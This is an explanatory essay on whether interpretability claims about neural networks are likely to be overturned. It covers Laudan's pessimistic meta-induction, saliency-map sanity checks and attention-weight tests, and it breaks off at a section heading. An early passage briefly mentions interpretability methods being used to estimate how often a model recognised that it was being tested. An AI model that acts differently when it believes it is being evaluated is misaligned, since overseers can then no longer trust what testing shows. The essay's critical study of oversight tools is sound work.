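# Overturned interpretability claims and the case for expecting current ones to fail

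## The argument from past failures

Interpretability research is the study of what goes on inside artificial neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers, chatbots and most other modern AI systems. For more than a decade, researchers have published many explanations of how particular networks work, such as which parts of a photograph a classifier relied on, what a single unit in a language model responds to, or which components carry out a given task. Other researchers later tested many of these and found that some were false and some held only under narrower conditions than originally thought.

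Philosophers of science call the general form of this argument the pessimistic meta-induction. It holds that because most successful scientific theories of the past proved false, today's successful theories are probably false as well. Applied to interpretability, it would predict that most of the explanations researchers now accept will also be overturned. This matters in practice because developers already use interpretability methods to judge whether a model is safe. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Story So Far* describes how the AI company Anthropic used several of these methods on its model Claude Mythos Preview, in part to estimate how often the model recognised that it was being tested.

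### Networks, activations and claims about them

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many small units, which researchers call neurons by loose analogy with the brain. A typical neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a fixed offset, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative:

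a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the offset, and a is the neuron's activation for that input. A neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 and an offset of 0.3 has an activation of 0.3 when it receives the numbers 2 and 1, and an activation of 0 when it receives 1 and 2. The next layer takes these activations as input, and so on until the last layer produces a result, such as a score for "cat" or a probability for each possible next word. Language models also contain other components, notably attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text. These components also work by arithmetic on lists of numbers.

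The weights and offsets are the network's parameters. A training procedure, rather than a person, adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are good. After training, the parameters normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Anyone who has the model's files can read all of these numbers, but as one of Robert Wiblin's podcast guests explained, we do not know what any of them mean.

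An interpretability claim is a statement about what some part of a network represents or does, or about why the network gave a particular output. Two examples are "this neuron responds to cats" and "the network labelled this husky a wolf because of the snow behind it". "This network labels 94 per cent of photographs correctly" is not an interpretability claim, because it concerns only the network's performance.

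A mechanistic claim specifies which internal parts cause a behaviour and by what computation. Someone might claim that six neurons in the third layer respond to whiskers and pointed ears, and that a neuron in the fourth layer adds up their activations and so raises the score for "cat". If this is true, setting the six activations to zero should lower the score, and copying their values from a run on a cat photograph into a run on a dog photograph should raise it.

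*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of mechanistic interpretability as uncovering the causal mechanisms underneath a network's behaviour. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) is stricter. It requires a mechanistic explanation to concern the network itself, refer to things really present in it, trace a chain of causes, and be falsifiable. On that definition, a claim that no experiment could overturn would not belong to the field, so the existence of overturned claims does not in itself discredit the field, though their number or the reasons people believed them could.

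### Laudan's argument

The standard source for the philosophical argument is the philosopher Larry Laudan. His target was scientific realism, roughly the view that the theories of a mature science are approximately true and that the things they postulate exist. Its defenders, Hilary Putnam among them, held that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, set out their reasoning in four steps, which in slightly simpler words are these:

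1. If theories are approximately true, they will typically succeed.
2. If the central terms of theories refer to real things, those theories will generally succeed.
3. Scientific theories do succeed.
4. So, probably, theories are approximately true and their central terms refer to real things.

Laudan counted a theory as successful if it had worked well, meaning that it had helped to explain a variety of things, had led to confirmed predictions and had broad scope. He kept the standard loose on purpose, because most of science would count as unsuccessful under a very demanding one and the realist would have nothing left to explain.

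He then looked for cases in which a theory's success did not match its truth. Some theories about real things did badly for a long time. Chemists of the eighteenth century mostly gave up on atoms, and geologists resisted the idea that continents move for some thirty years. Successful theories whose central entities do not exist are more damaging to the realist. Nineteenth-century physicists explained reflection, refraction and polarisation by waves in the optical aether, an invisible medium that physicists no longer believe in. Augustin Fresnel's version of the theory even yielded the surprising prediction of a bright spot at the centre of a circular disc's shadow, which was then observed.

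Laudan listed twelve theories of this sort: the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine, the effluvia that supposedly explained static electricity, the geology of a universal flood, the phlogiston that chemists once thought burning bodies released, caloric (heat as a fluid), the vibratory theory of heat, vital forces, the electromagnetic aether, the optical aether, circular inertia and spontaneous generation. He added that the list could go on *ad nauseam*, and guessed ("I daresay") that for every successful past theory whose central terms refer to something real, there were half a dozen whose central terms do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* prints the list with a thirteenth entry, a gravitational ether, and objects that it is unclear where the ratio comes from or how anyone should count theories.

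Laudan's conclusion was more modest than his reputation suggests. He held that a theory's success does not justify believing that its central terms refer, and that realists cannot explain why so many false theories succeeded. At the end of the paper, he said he did not claim to have shown that realism is impossible in principle. Three years later, in a reply to critics titled *Realism Without the Real*, Laudan (1984) described the paper as an attempt to raise doubts about what realism can explain.

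The more sweeping argument infers that present theories are false because past ones were. Putnam had already sketched it in 1978 as a threat that realists had to answer, and had called it a meta-induction. Many readers have since found it in Laudan too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the reading on which the record makes it likely that current theories are false from the reading on which it only removes a reason for thinking them true. Philosophers have replied to both, often by pointing to the parts of old theories that survived.

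The inductive reading of interpretability's past failures requires a failure rate, and it requires the old cases to be representative of the new ones. The other reading, that past failures remove a reason to believe current claims, does not require a rate. If a certain kind of picture looks just as convincing when it comes from a network that has learned nothing, then looking convincing is no reason to believe the next such picture, whatever proportion of past claims has failed.

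### The argument applied to interpretability

A search of preprints and the web turns up no author who applies the pessimistic meta-induction to interpretability by name, though such a search can miss one, especially among the papers of 2026. Ayonrinde and Jaburi come closest in subject, and they lean the other way: they hold that networks contain implicit explanations which people can extract and understand. A pessimist about the record could accept even that, since the right explanation may exist while the published ones miss it. The argument therefore has to be put together from its parts:

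1. Past interpretability claims had good support by the standards of their day.
2. Most of those claims failed.
3. Current claims resemble the past ones in the respects that matter.
4. So most current claims will fail.

To establish premise 1, a critic would have to show that researchers accepted the old claims on evidence comparable to what Laudan called success. His aether theories had passed hard tests, including the prediction of the bright spot. It is doubtful that many early interpretability claims had. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) examined two popular families of methods, pictures of what mattered in an input and labels for single neurons. It criticized researchers who used them for relying too often on visual appeal, quantifying little, and not stating clearly what result would count against their claims. If a claim never faced a severe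 test, we can infer little from its later collapse about claims that have. Adding "by the standards of their day" saves premise 1 only by lowering the standard of evidence, which makes the argument depend more on premise 3.

Premise 2 depends on a count of failures, so a critic has to decide what counts as one failure. One experiment can discredit a method that hundreds of papers have used, and this could be counted as one failure or as hundreds. The count also has to include claims that nobody has rechecked. If a field has 100 published claims, and researchers recheck the 20 that look most doubtful and find 16 of them false, the failure rate is 80 per cent among the rechecked claims but could be anywhere from 16 to 96 per cent among all 100.

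Premise 3 depends most on the kind of evidence behind a claim. A new claim that rests on the same kind of evidence as a failed one has the same problem, even if the network is larger and the authors are more careful. If a claim has already passed the test that its predecessors failed, it avoids that problem, although it may have others. Leavitt and Morcos mention a pattern that favours the pessimist. Some of the researchers who exposed flaws in the picture methods designed sturdier replacements, and further studies then found significant limitations in those too. Leavitt and Morcos themselves took this as a sign of how much iteration and replication matter.

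The conclusion should also distinguish between claims that will fail and claims that are false. A false claim never visibly fails if nobody retests it. And people sometimes call a line of work a failure even though its claims are true, because the claims take too many resources to obtain or are of no use to anyone.

### Critics who argue from the record

That last ambiguity runs through the bluntest recent attack on the field. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-author Laura Hiscott published it on 15 May 2025 in AI Frontiers, an outlet for commentary on AI. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, write that companies and institutes have spent a decade and a half, and millions of dollars, on findings that caused short-lived excitement, and that "none have stood the test of time". They give five cases:

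- feature visualisations, which are images meant to show what a neuron responds to;
- saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to the output;
- a neuron in the language model BERT whose apparent meaning vanished when researchers switched to another dataset;
- a months-long analysis of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind;
- sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that re-express a model's activations through a few active units.

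They also argue from first principles that, because an advanced model's parameters fill terabytes, a one-paragraph summary of its behaviour would probably omit the rare cases in which much of the danger lies.

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that funders and researchers should put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability and plan on the assumption that it will not work out. Whether to do so is logically separate from whether current claims are false, as two of their own cases show. In the Chinchilla study, the researchers did find components that appeared to take part in the task, and Hendrycks and Hiscott object that the work took months and that the explanation was partial. Their most concrete point against sparse autoencoders is that the method did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, which could be true even if the features it finds are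 real. False claims would not by themselves justify cutting resources either, since a funder could sensibly back a field in which nine out of ten claims are false if the tenth is valuable enough.

How bad the record they cite looks also depends on how it is worded. Their newsletter edition opens with the news that Google DeepMind was deprioritising its work on mechanistic interpretability. In the edition on AI Frontiers' website, the same sentence mentions only sparse autoencoders, a much smaller retreat. Nor are they pessimistic about every claim about a network's internals. They recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks has helped to develop and which looks for meaning in patterns across many neurons. Its results are also interpretability claims, though not mechanistic ones, so an argument that interpretability claims in general will fail because past ones did would apply to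 them too.

Other writers have drawn different advice from much the same history. Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to keep their intuitions and turn them into hypotheses that an experiment could refute. The forum post *Why I’m Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* explains a change of research direction. It calls mechanistic interpretability disappointing because, if its methods worked well, researchers should by now have mapped many interesting circuits in mid-sized open models.

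A writer on an AI safety research forum makes a milder complaint. The writer argues that saliency maps, the study of single neurons and sparse autoencoders all became popular through hype and then stalled, because interpretability lacks the public benchmarks that quickly expose bad ideas elsewhere in machine learning. As an example of how researchers can be misled, the writer recalls an experiment in which scientists applied the standard tools of neuroscience to an old microprocessor that engineers understand completely, and got plausible explanations that missed how the chip works. The writer advises researchers to ask where they might be fooling themselves and to devise a test that would reveal it, but thinks sparse autoencoders may still hold some promise.

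Christopher Potts of Stanford University disputes the record of failure. His *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) lists findings about the insides of networks that led engineers to better designs, which is hard to reconcile with Hendrycks and Hiscott's view that the returns have been close to nil. He concedes that he had no success story to offer on safety, and recommends proceeding "claim by claim" rather than dismissing whole areas. Astral Codex Ten (2026) describes high hopes in 2023, disappointment in 2024 and 2025, and renewed excitement afterward, and calls sparse autoencoders muddled but good enough for some everyday work. A method can evidently remain somewhat useful as a tool after losing credibility as a theory of what networks represent.

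### Four verdicts

Four terms are enough to describe the possible results of checking claims one by one. An invented claim about a spam filter illustrates how they differ: neuron 7 responds to words about money, and the filter uses it to decide what is spam.

| Verdict | Meaning | What a later test of the claim might find |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | False as stated | Setting neuron 7 to zero changes the filter's decision on none of 10,000 emails, because no later layer uses it. |
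| Narrowed | True only in a smaller range | The claim holds for English emails. In German ones the neuron responds to long words. |
| Not unique | One of several explanations that fit | "Words about urgency" fits the same results equally well, because in the test emails every mention of money came with a demand to hurry. |
| Standing | Still supported after testing | On new emails that separate money from urgency, the neuron and the filter behave as the claim predicts. |

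"Not unique" is the least familiar of these verdicts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the criteria used in mechanistic interpretability guarantee a single explanation for a given behaviour. If they do not, a claim can pass every accepted test and still have rivals that pass them too. Such a claim may well be true, but there is no reason to prefer it to its rivals. A "not unique" verdict therefore supports the version of the pessimistic argument in which current claims lack justification, but gives little support to the version that predicts they are false.

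Narrowed claims pose a different problem for the pessimist. The theories on Laudan's list are there because the things they postulated do not exist. A theory that was partly wrong about a real thing did not qualify. For the sake of argument, Laudan adopted Putnam's generous account of reference, under which John Dalton's atoms and Niels Bohr's electrons count as real despite the many false things Dalton and Bohr believed about them. By that standard, a claim about neuron 7 that holds in English but fails in German would not belong on the list. The failure could still seriously disappoint someone who had planned to use the neuron to filter German mail.

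The number of claims that have "failed" therefore depends heavily on which verdicts count as failure. Suppose that, of twenty claims, later work refutes five, narrows eight, shows four to be not unique and leaves three standing. The failure rate is 25 per cent if only refutation counts, and 85 per cent if narrowing and non-uniqueness count too. It reaches 100 per cent if the standing claims also count because they are incomplete, have no practical use yet or might still be overturned. By that standard every possible experimental result is a failure, so premise 2 is true by definition and the experiments provide no evidence for it.

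## Saliency maps, accepted because they looked right

Saliency maps, which come second on Hendrycks and Hiscott's list of failures, are often heat maps laid over photographs. If a network labels a photograph "junco" (a small bird) and the map highlights the area around the bird's head, most people will conclude that the network recognised the bird by its head. That conclusion is an interpretability claim, and for some years researchers had little evidence for such claims besides how the maps looked.

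### Three ways to compute a map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the score that a network gives to one class. They started from the simplest possible classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. There, the size of a pixel's weight tells you how important the pixel is. A deep network is far more complicated, but for very small changes to one particular image it behaves almost like the simple classifier. The weights of this local approximation are the gradient: for each pixel, the amount by which the class score S changes per unit of change in the pixel's value x, while all other pixels stay fixed. The saliency of the pixel is the size of that number:

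M = |∂S/∂x|

For colour images, they took the largest of the pixel's three values. One backward pass through the network, also used in training, computes the gradient for every pixel.

These maps tend to be speckled and hard to read. Guided backpropagation, which Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues proposed in 2014, cleans them up by changing one rule. The backward pass works from the class score down to the pixels, layer by layer. When a gradient R arrives at a neuron with activation a, the neuron passes on R′ to the layer below:

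- ordinary gradient: R′ = R if a > 0, otherwise 0
- guided backpropagation: R′ = R if a > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

The extra condition discards every negative gradient during the backward pass. The resulting maps show crisp outlines of the object, but they no longer show the gradient of the class score.

Integrated gradients, a 2017 method of Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan, addresses a different fault. Suppose that a score equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only reason the score is not zero. Integrated gradients therefore compares the input with a baseline x̄, usually a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line between the two:

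IG = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

With a baseline of 0, the average gradient in the example is 0.5. The attribution is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the difference in score. For an image with many pixels, the attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. Researchers call this property completeness.

The evidence for these methods was uneven. Simonyan and colleagues mostly showed example maps, but they also reported one result that did not depend on judging maps by eye. They used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 contest and got an error of 46.4 per cent. The winner got 29.9 per cent, but Simonyan's network was never told where objects were, and it still beat the group's entry from the previous year, which had been trained with that information. So the maps do tend to highlight the object. This doesn't show that the network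 relied on the highlighted pixels, because a method that found the most prominent thing in each photograph might do as well.

Guided backpropagation had less formal justification than integrated gradients. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) noted in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that the relation between its attractive pictures and the network's decisions had remained largely unexplored. Integrated gradients had formal properties such as completeness to support it, but completeness is a property of the formula. A map can have it and still give the reader no accurate information about how the network would behave on a slightly different image.

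### Scrambling the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues at Google Brain proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the correct map. If a map shows what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a classifier of everyday photographs, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting next to the output and working down until nothing learned remained. In a second version, they scrambled one layer at a time and left the rest alone. They ran the same tests on small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

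They used four measures to compare the maps before and after. Two were rank correlations between pixel values, one of which ignored the sign of each value. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and the fourth compared the directions of edges in the maps.

Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed at any stage, and neither did those from Guided GradCAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by a coarser map taken from the network's last convolutional layer. GradCAM, which is the coarser map alone, did change, and so did the plain gradient. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signed correlation fell to zero almost at once, but after several stages of scrambling the bird was still visible and the correlation that ignored signs remained high. Adebayo and colleagues traced this to the multiplication by the input, since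 a picture is still visible after being multiplied by random noise. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, a 2023 review, counts only two of the tested methods as having fully passed.

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to more than 95 per cent accuracy on the shuffled set. The networks could only do this by memorising the labels, and they did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. The researchers argued, by comparison, that if an explanation stays the same after diagnoses are assigned to CT scans at random, it explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

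Finally, they compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions without using a trained network. The two looked strikingly alike. This supports the pessimistic case however many of the maps were wrong. Some guided-backpropagation maps may well have marked pixels that the network used, but nobody could have learned that by looking at them.

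### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie and colleagues explained how this can happen. A convolutional network starts with filters, small grids of weights that it slides across the image. Take a filter with random weights w and a patch of the image y. The filter is active on the patch only if the weighted sum w·y is positive, so the active filters lean, on average, towards the patch. If the weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation c, and inactive filters count as zero, the average filter is

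(c/√2π) × y/‖y‖

which is a faint copy of the patch itself.

The plain gradient is a weighted sum of the active filters, with both positive and negative coefficients. In a random network the terms cancel, and the map is noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive coefficients, so nothing cancels, and the faint copies of the original picture add up until it reappears. The choice of class affects only the coefficients, so it has almost no effect on the map.

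The trick works because the patches are small. Nie and colleagues estimated that about a thousand filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, are enough for a good copy. When they instead connected every neuron to the whole image, even 70,000 neurons gave a worse picture than 64 filters had.

In a trained network, the convolutional layers respond to edges and other patterns and filter out plain areas, so guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image, but it recovers the same part for every class. Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 photographs and found that they differed far more under the plain gradient than under guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that a trained network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided backpropagation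 map looked almost the same. They thank a colleague in their acknowledgements for finding an error in the proof of the main theorem, but these experiments do not depend on the proof.

### Deleting the marked pixels

A map can depend on the network and still mark the wrong pixels. The obvious test is to delete the pixels that the map ranks highest and see how much worse the network does. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that images with deleted pixels are unlike anything in the training set, so the network may fail because the images are unfamiliar rather than because information is missing. They therefore deleted the pixels from the training images as well, trained a new network from scratch, and measured its accuracy.

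With a random 90 per cent of the pixels removed from each photograph, an existing network's accuracy was 0.5 per cent and a retrained network's was 63.53 per cent, compared with 76.68 per cent on intact images. Earlier deletion tests without retraining may therefore have measured mostly how badly networks handle images with missing pixels.

Hooker and colleagues put 18 ways of ranking pixels through this test on three large image datasets, training five networks for each setting. If a method ranks pixels well, deleting its top choices should lower accuracy more than deleting pixels at random. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than random deletion. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, did worse than a single map. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the noisy maps before averaging them and one that takes their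 variance, did far better than random. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) repeated the test on a set of small images. GradCAM did well there, and integrated gradients did poorly despite its mathematical properties.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that their results are limited because the test measures a new network rather than the one that the map explains. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so the original network may have relied on exactly the pixels that a map marked, while the new one may have learned to use the pixels next to them. Although a good score is strong evidence for a method, a bad score is therefore weaker evidence against it.

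### What an attribution cannot tell you

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what people could safely infer from an attribution, even one computed perfectly. They considered two practical questions. The first, which they call recourse, is whether to raise or lower a feature, for example whether a higher income would help a loan application. The second, spurious feature detection, is whether the model reacts to a feature at all, for example to a watermark on an X-ray.

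Their theorem covers methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Linearity requires that if a model only adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that divides the score among the features using a formula from game theory. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values some distance from the input, and that the family of possible models is flexible enough to contain simple bent lines, a condition that any reasonably large neural network meets.

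Two models can give a feature the same attribution but respond differently to a change in it, as an invented example with one feature shows. Two loan models both give a score of 0 to the baseline income of 0 and a score of 1 to the applicant's income of 1. In model A, the score rises steadily with income. In model B, it rises to 1.2 at an income of 0.8, then falls, and is still falling when it reaches 1 at the applicant's income. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the difference in score between the applicant and the baseline, which is 1 for both models. Yet a small increase in income would raise the applicant's score in model A and lower it in model B.

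Bilodeau and colleagues proved that one can always find such pairs. Suppose a user has a rule for turning attributions into answers. Its sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which it gets the two possible answers right, taken over the least favourable models. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No rule that looks only at the attributions can guarantee better results than a coin toss, which gives 0.5 for each. But the plain gradient is always right about sufficiently small changes. A published analysis of clinical trials had inferred from near-zero SHAP values that certain eligibility criteria did not affect patients' survival. The theorem shows that this inference is not valid in general.

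The worst case could be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical ones. For one very simple family of curves, they proved that the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time. They then trained networks on eight standard datasets and found that integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing on both questions. The plain gradient and other local methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. The image result is limited because each "feature" was a single pixel, and people usually look at whole regions of a map. They recommend defining the question first, then answering it by running the model many times with the feature changed.

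More recent theorems trace attribution failures to correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated, and recommends scoring features in groups. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

### Objections to the randomisation test

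Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, objected in 2018 to the test that discredited guided backpropagation. They argued that integrated gradients passes the test if one keeps the signs of its attributions, as the signed correlations of Adebayo and colleagues also indicate.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task distorts the result. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a random network's map and a trained network's map may both mark it because there is nothing else to mark. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and what the test images look like.

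Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct map is known and differs from what an untrained network would produce. In one, they added a rectangle or circle to some of the digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label only the espresso. Guided backpropagation now passed. Its maps marked the digit for one network and the shape for the other, and marked the espresso but not the baboon. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map that ignores the network is useless, but they conclude that the test, done properly, may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

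Adebayo and colleagues went too far in calling methods such as guided backpropagation independent of the model. Nie and colleagues had evidence of this by 2018: guided backpropagation recovered every detail of an image from a random network, but only selected patches from a trained one. The maps depend on what the convolutional layers let through, and Yona and Greenfeld's network had presumably learned to filter out baboons. But these comparisons were between networks, so they do not undermine the finding that guided backpropagation gives almost the same map for every class within one network.

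Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised the measure of similarity. SSIM is a product, and one of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between patches of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a method produces pure noise, the covariance is zero and the similarity is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A perfectly useless method would therefore do very well, and the plain gradient may owe some of its good score to being noisy.

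They also argued that a faithful map should partly survive randomisation. If the lower layers filter out a patch of grass, it stays irrelevant however the layers above are randomised. Strongly active units also tend to keep their influence. If one of two equally large groups of units is at least ten times as active as the other, the weaker group has, by their formula, about a 3 per cent chance of contributing more after randomisation. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged, so randomising that layer may barely alter the output.

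When Binder and colleagues instead blurred the patches that each map ranked highest, guided backpropagation predicted the drop in the network's score better than the plain gradient or integrated gradients did. So did layer-wise relevance propagation, which several of the team had helped to invent and which also does badly on the randomisation test. They did not retrain the network, so Hooker and colleagues' objection applies to this result. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test can show whether scrambling affects a map at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

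### Saliency maps in 2025 and 2026

The randomisation test is now routine, but only some papers take account of the criticisms of it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, lists it among the standard measures of an explanation's fidelity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be useless for a given task. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the objections of Binder and colleagues and uses the test only as a supplementary diagnostic. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) still describes a complete change in the map as the desirable outcome.

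Papers introducing new saliency methods now usually offer more evidence than attractive pictures. The maps in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) can look like an edge detector's output, so the paper tests how much they change when the network's weights are fully randomised. On 100 photographs, the correlation between the old and new maps was 0.278, and the regions they selected overlapped by only about 4 per cent. Other uses of the test are less convincing. *LAYER* (2025), a medical-imaging study of low back pain, takes a drop in the average size of its saliency scores as proof that they reflect learned weights. But a random network could respond more weakly to everything and give smaller scores in the same pattern.

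One of the original claims, that a guided-backpropagation map shows why a network chose one class over another, has been refuted. The claims for the plain gradient and integrated gradients hold in a narrower form. The gradient reliably describes the effect of tiny changes to the input, and integrated gradients depends on the trained weights if the signs of the attributions are kept, but neither reliably identifies the pixels that carry the information. A complete and linear attribution does not determine how the model behaves, because models that behave in opposite ways can share the same attribution. Simonyan and colleagues' finding that gradient maps help to locate objects still stands.

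Current claims about saliency maps are based less on visual appeal than those made in 2013 or 2014. Many are based instead on the randomisation test, which can detect a map that does not depend on the network but cannot show that a map is correct.

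## Attention weights, read as reasons

A network computes attention weights on the way to its output, so anyone can read them off without the extra calculation that a saliency map requires. They can then shade each word of a text by its weight, and in the 2010s many researchers took this shading as a record of the network's reasons.

### Three words and their weights

Take a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and give it the words "truly awful film". The first part of the network, the encoder, turns each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The attention layer then computes a score s for each word and converts the scores into weights:

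αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃))

The weights are always positive and always sum to 1. Scores of 0, 2 and 1 give weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The layer multiplies each vector by its weight and adds up the results, and the rest of the network sees only this total. Suppose that each vector is a single number, and that negative numbers stand for disapproval: 0 for "truly", −3 for "awful" and 0.5 for "film". The total is

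0.09 × 0 + 0.67 × (−3) + 0.24 × 0.5 = −1.89

and the network labels the review negative. It seems natural to say that it did so because of "awful", and here that is correct. If "truly" and "awful" swap weights, the total rises to −0.15 and the verdict nearly disappears.

Most of the networks in the dispute had recurrent encoders, which read a text word by word and carry a running state. The vector stored for "film" therefore also contains information about the words around it. Suppose the encoder has spread the negative sentiment of "awful" evenly across the three words, so that their vectors are −1.9, −2.0 and −1.8. Any attention weights that sum to 1 then give a total between −2.0 and −1.8. The shading still highlights "awful", but the weights have almost no influence on the result.

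Researchers usually assumed that heavily weighted words are responsible for a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, quote a typical statement from a 2016 paper by Jiwei Li and colleagues: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models." Jain and Wallace add that one of them had made such claims himself. As far as they knew, nobody had formally tested the assumption, so the case is a weak precedent for expecting current interpretability claims to fail.

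### Other weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace tested the assumption on seven text classification datasets, including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. They also used two question-answering datasets and a dataset of sentence pairs, where the task is to predict whether one sentence follows from the other. Their main network was a BiLSTM, a recurrent encoder that processes text in both directions, with an attention layer on top.

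They first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and leave-one-out (the change in the output when the word is removed). They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Depending on the dataset and class, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradient, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and leave-one-out. A τ of 0.4 means that the two rankings disagree about three pairs in ten.

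Neither measure is a gold standard, as the failure of gradient maps in the pixel-deletion tests shows, and Jain and Wallace did not treat either as one. They also admitted that the many irrelevant words in a text could add noise and lower τ. But noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradient and leave-one-out, and those two agreed considerably better than either did with attention. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent encoder with a simple one that processes each word separately, the average τ between attention and gradient rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Attention may still agree with the other measures about the few most important words and disagree about the rest.

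The second experiment kept the encoder's vectors fixed and shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times for each text. In many cases the output typically changed little, even though one word had held a large share of the weight. Predictions of diabetes from discharge summaries were an exception. They changed a lot when the weight moved to other words, probably because they depend on a few telltale words.

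In the third experiment, they searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the two sets put all their weight on different words. For many texts, the search found weights that came close to this maximum. In one negative film review, the word with the most weight changed from "waste" to "was", but the predicted probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. For positive diabetes cases, it was again harder to change the weights much without moving the prediction.

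### Removing the heaviest items

At about the same time, Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran a test that was easier for attention weights to pass. They asked only whether the weights identify the important inputs to the attention layer, whatever the encoder had put into those inputs, and not whether they identify the important words of the original text. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others so that they again summed to 1, and ran the rest of the network. Their networks sorted questions by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews, with five or ten possible answers.

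Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one, and most of the exceptions were near ties, so the weights carry some information about importance. But in the vast majority of cases, removing the top item did not change the network's answer. Redundancy may partly explain this, since a question about sport can mention sport in several sentences.

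To allow for redundancy, they removed items one at a time, in order of attention weight, until the answer changed. They then repeated this with the items ranked by gradient, reasoning that a good ranking should change the answer after few removals. In all 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In ten of the 16, it needed fewer removals for more than half of the texts.

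The result depended on the type of encoder. With recurrent encoders that fed hundreds of words into one attention layer, the answer often stayed the same until most of the attention weight was removed. It changed much sooner with encoders that mix each word only with its near neighbours, and sooner still with no encoder. In the networks without an encoder, attention ranked items about as well as the gradient did, or better. In the three-word example, too, the weights are informative as long as each vector still represents only one word.

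### The reply, test by test

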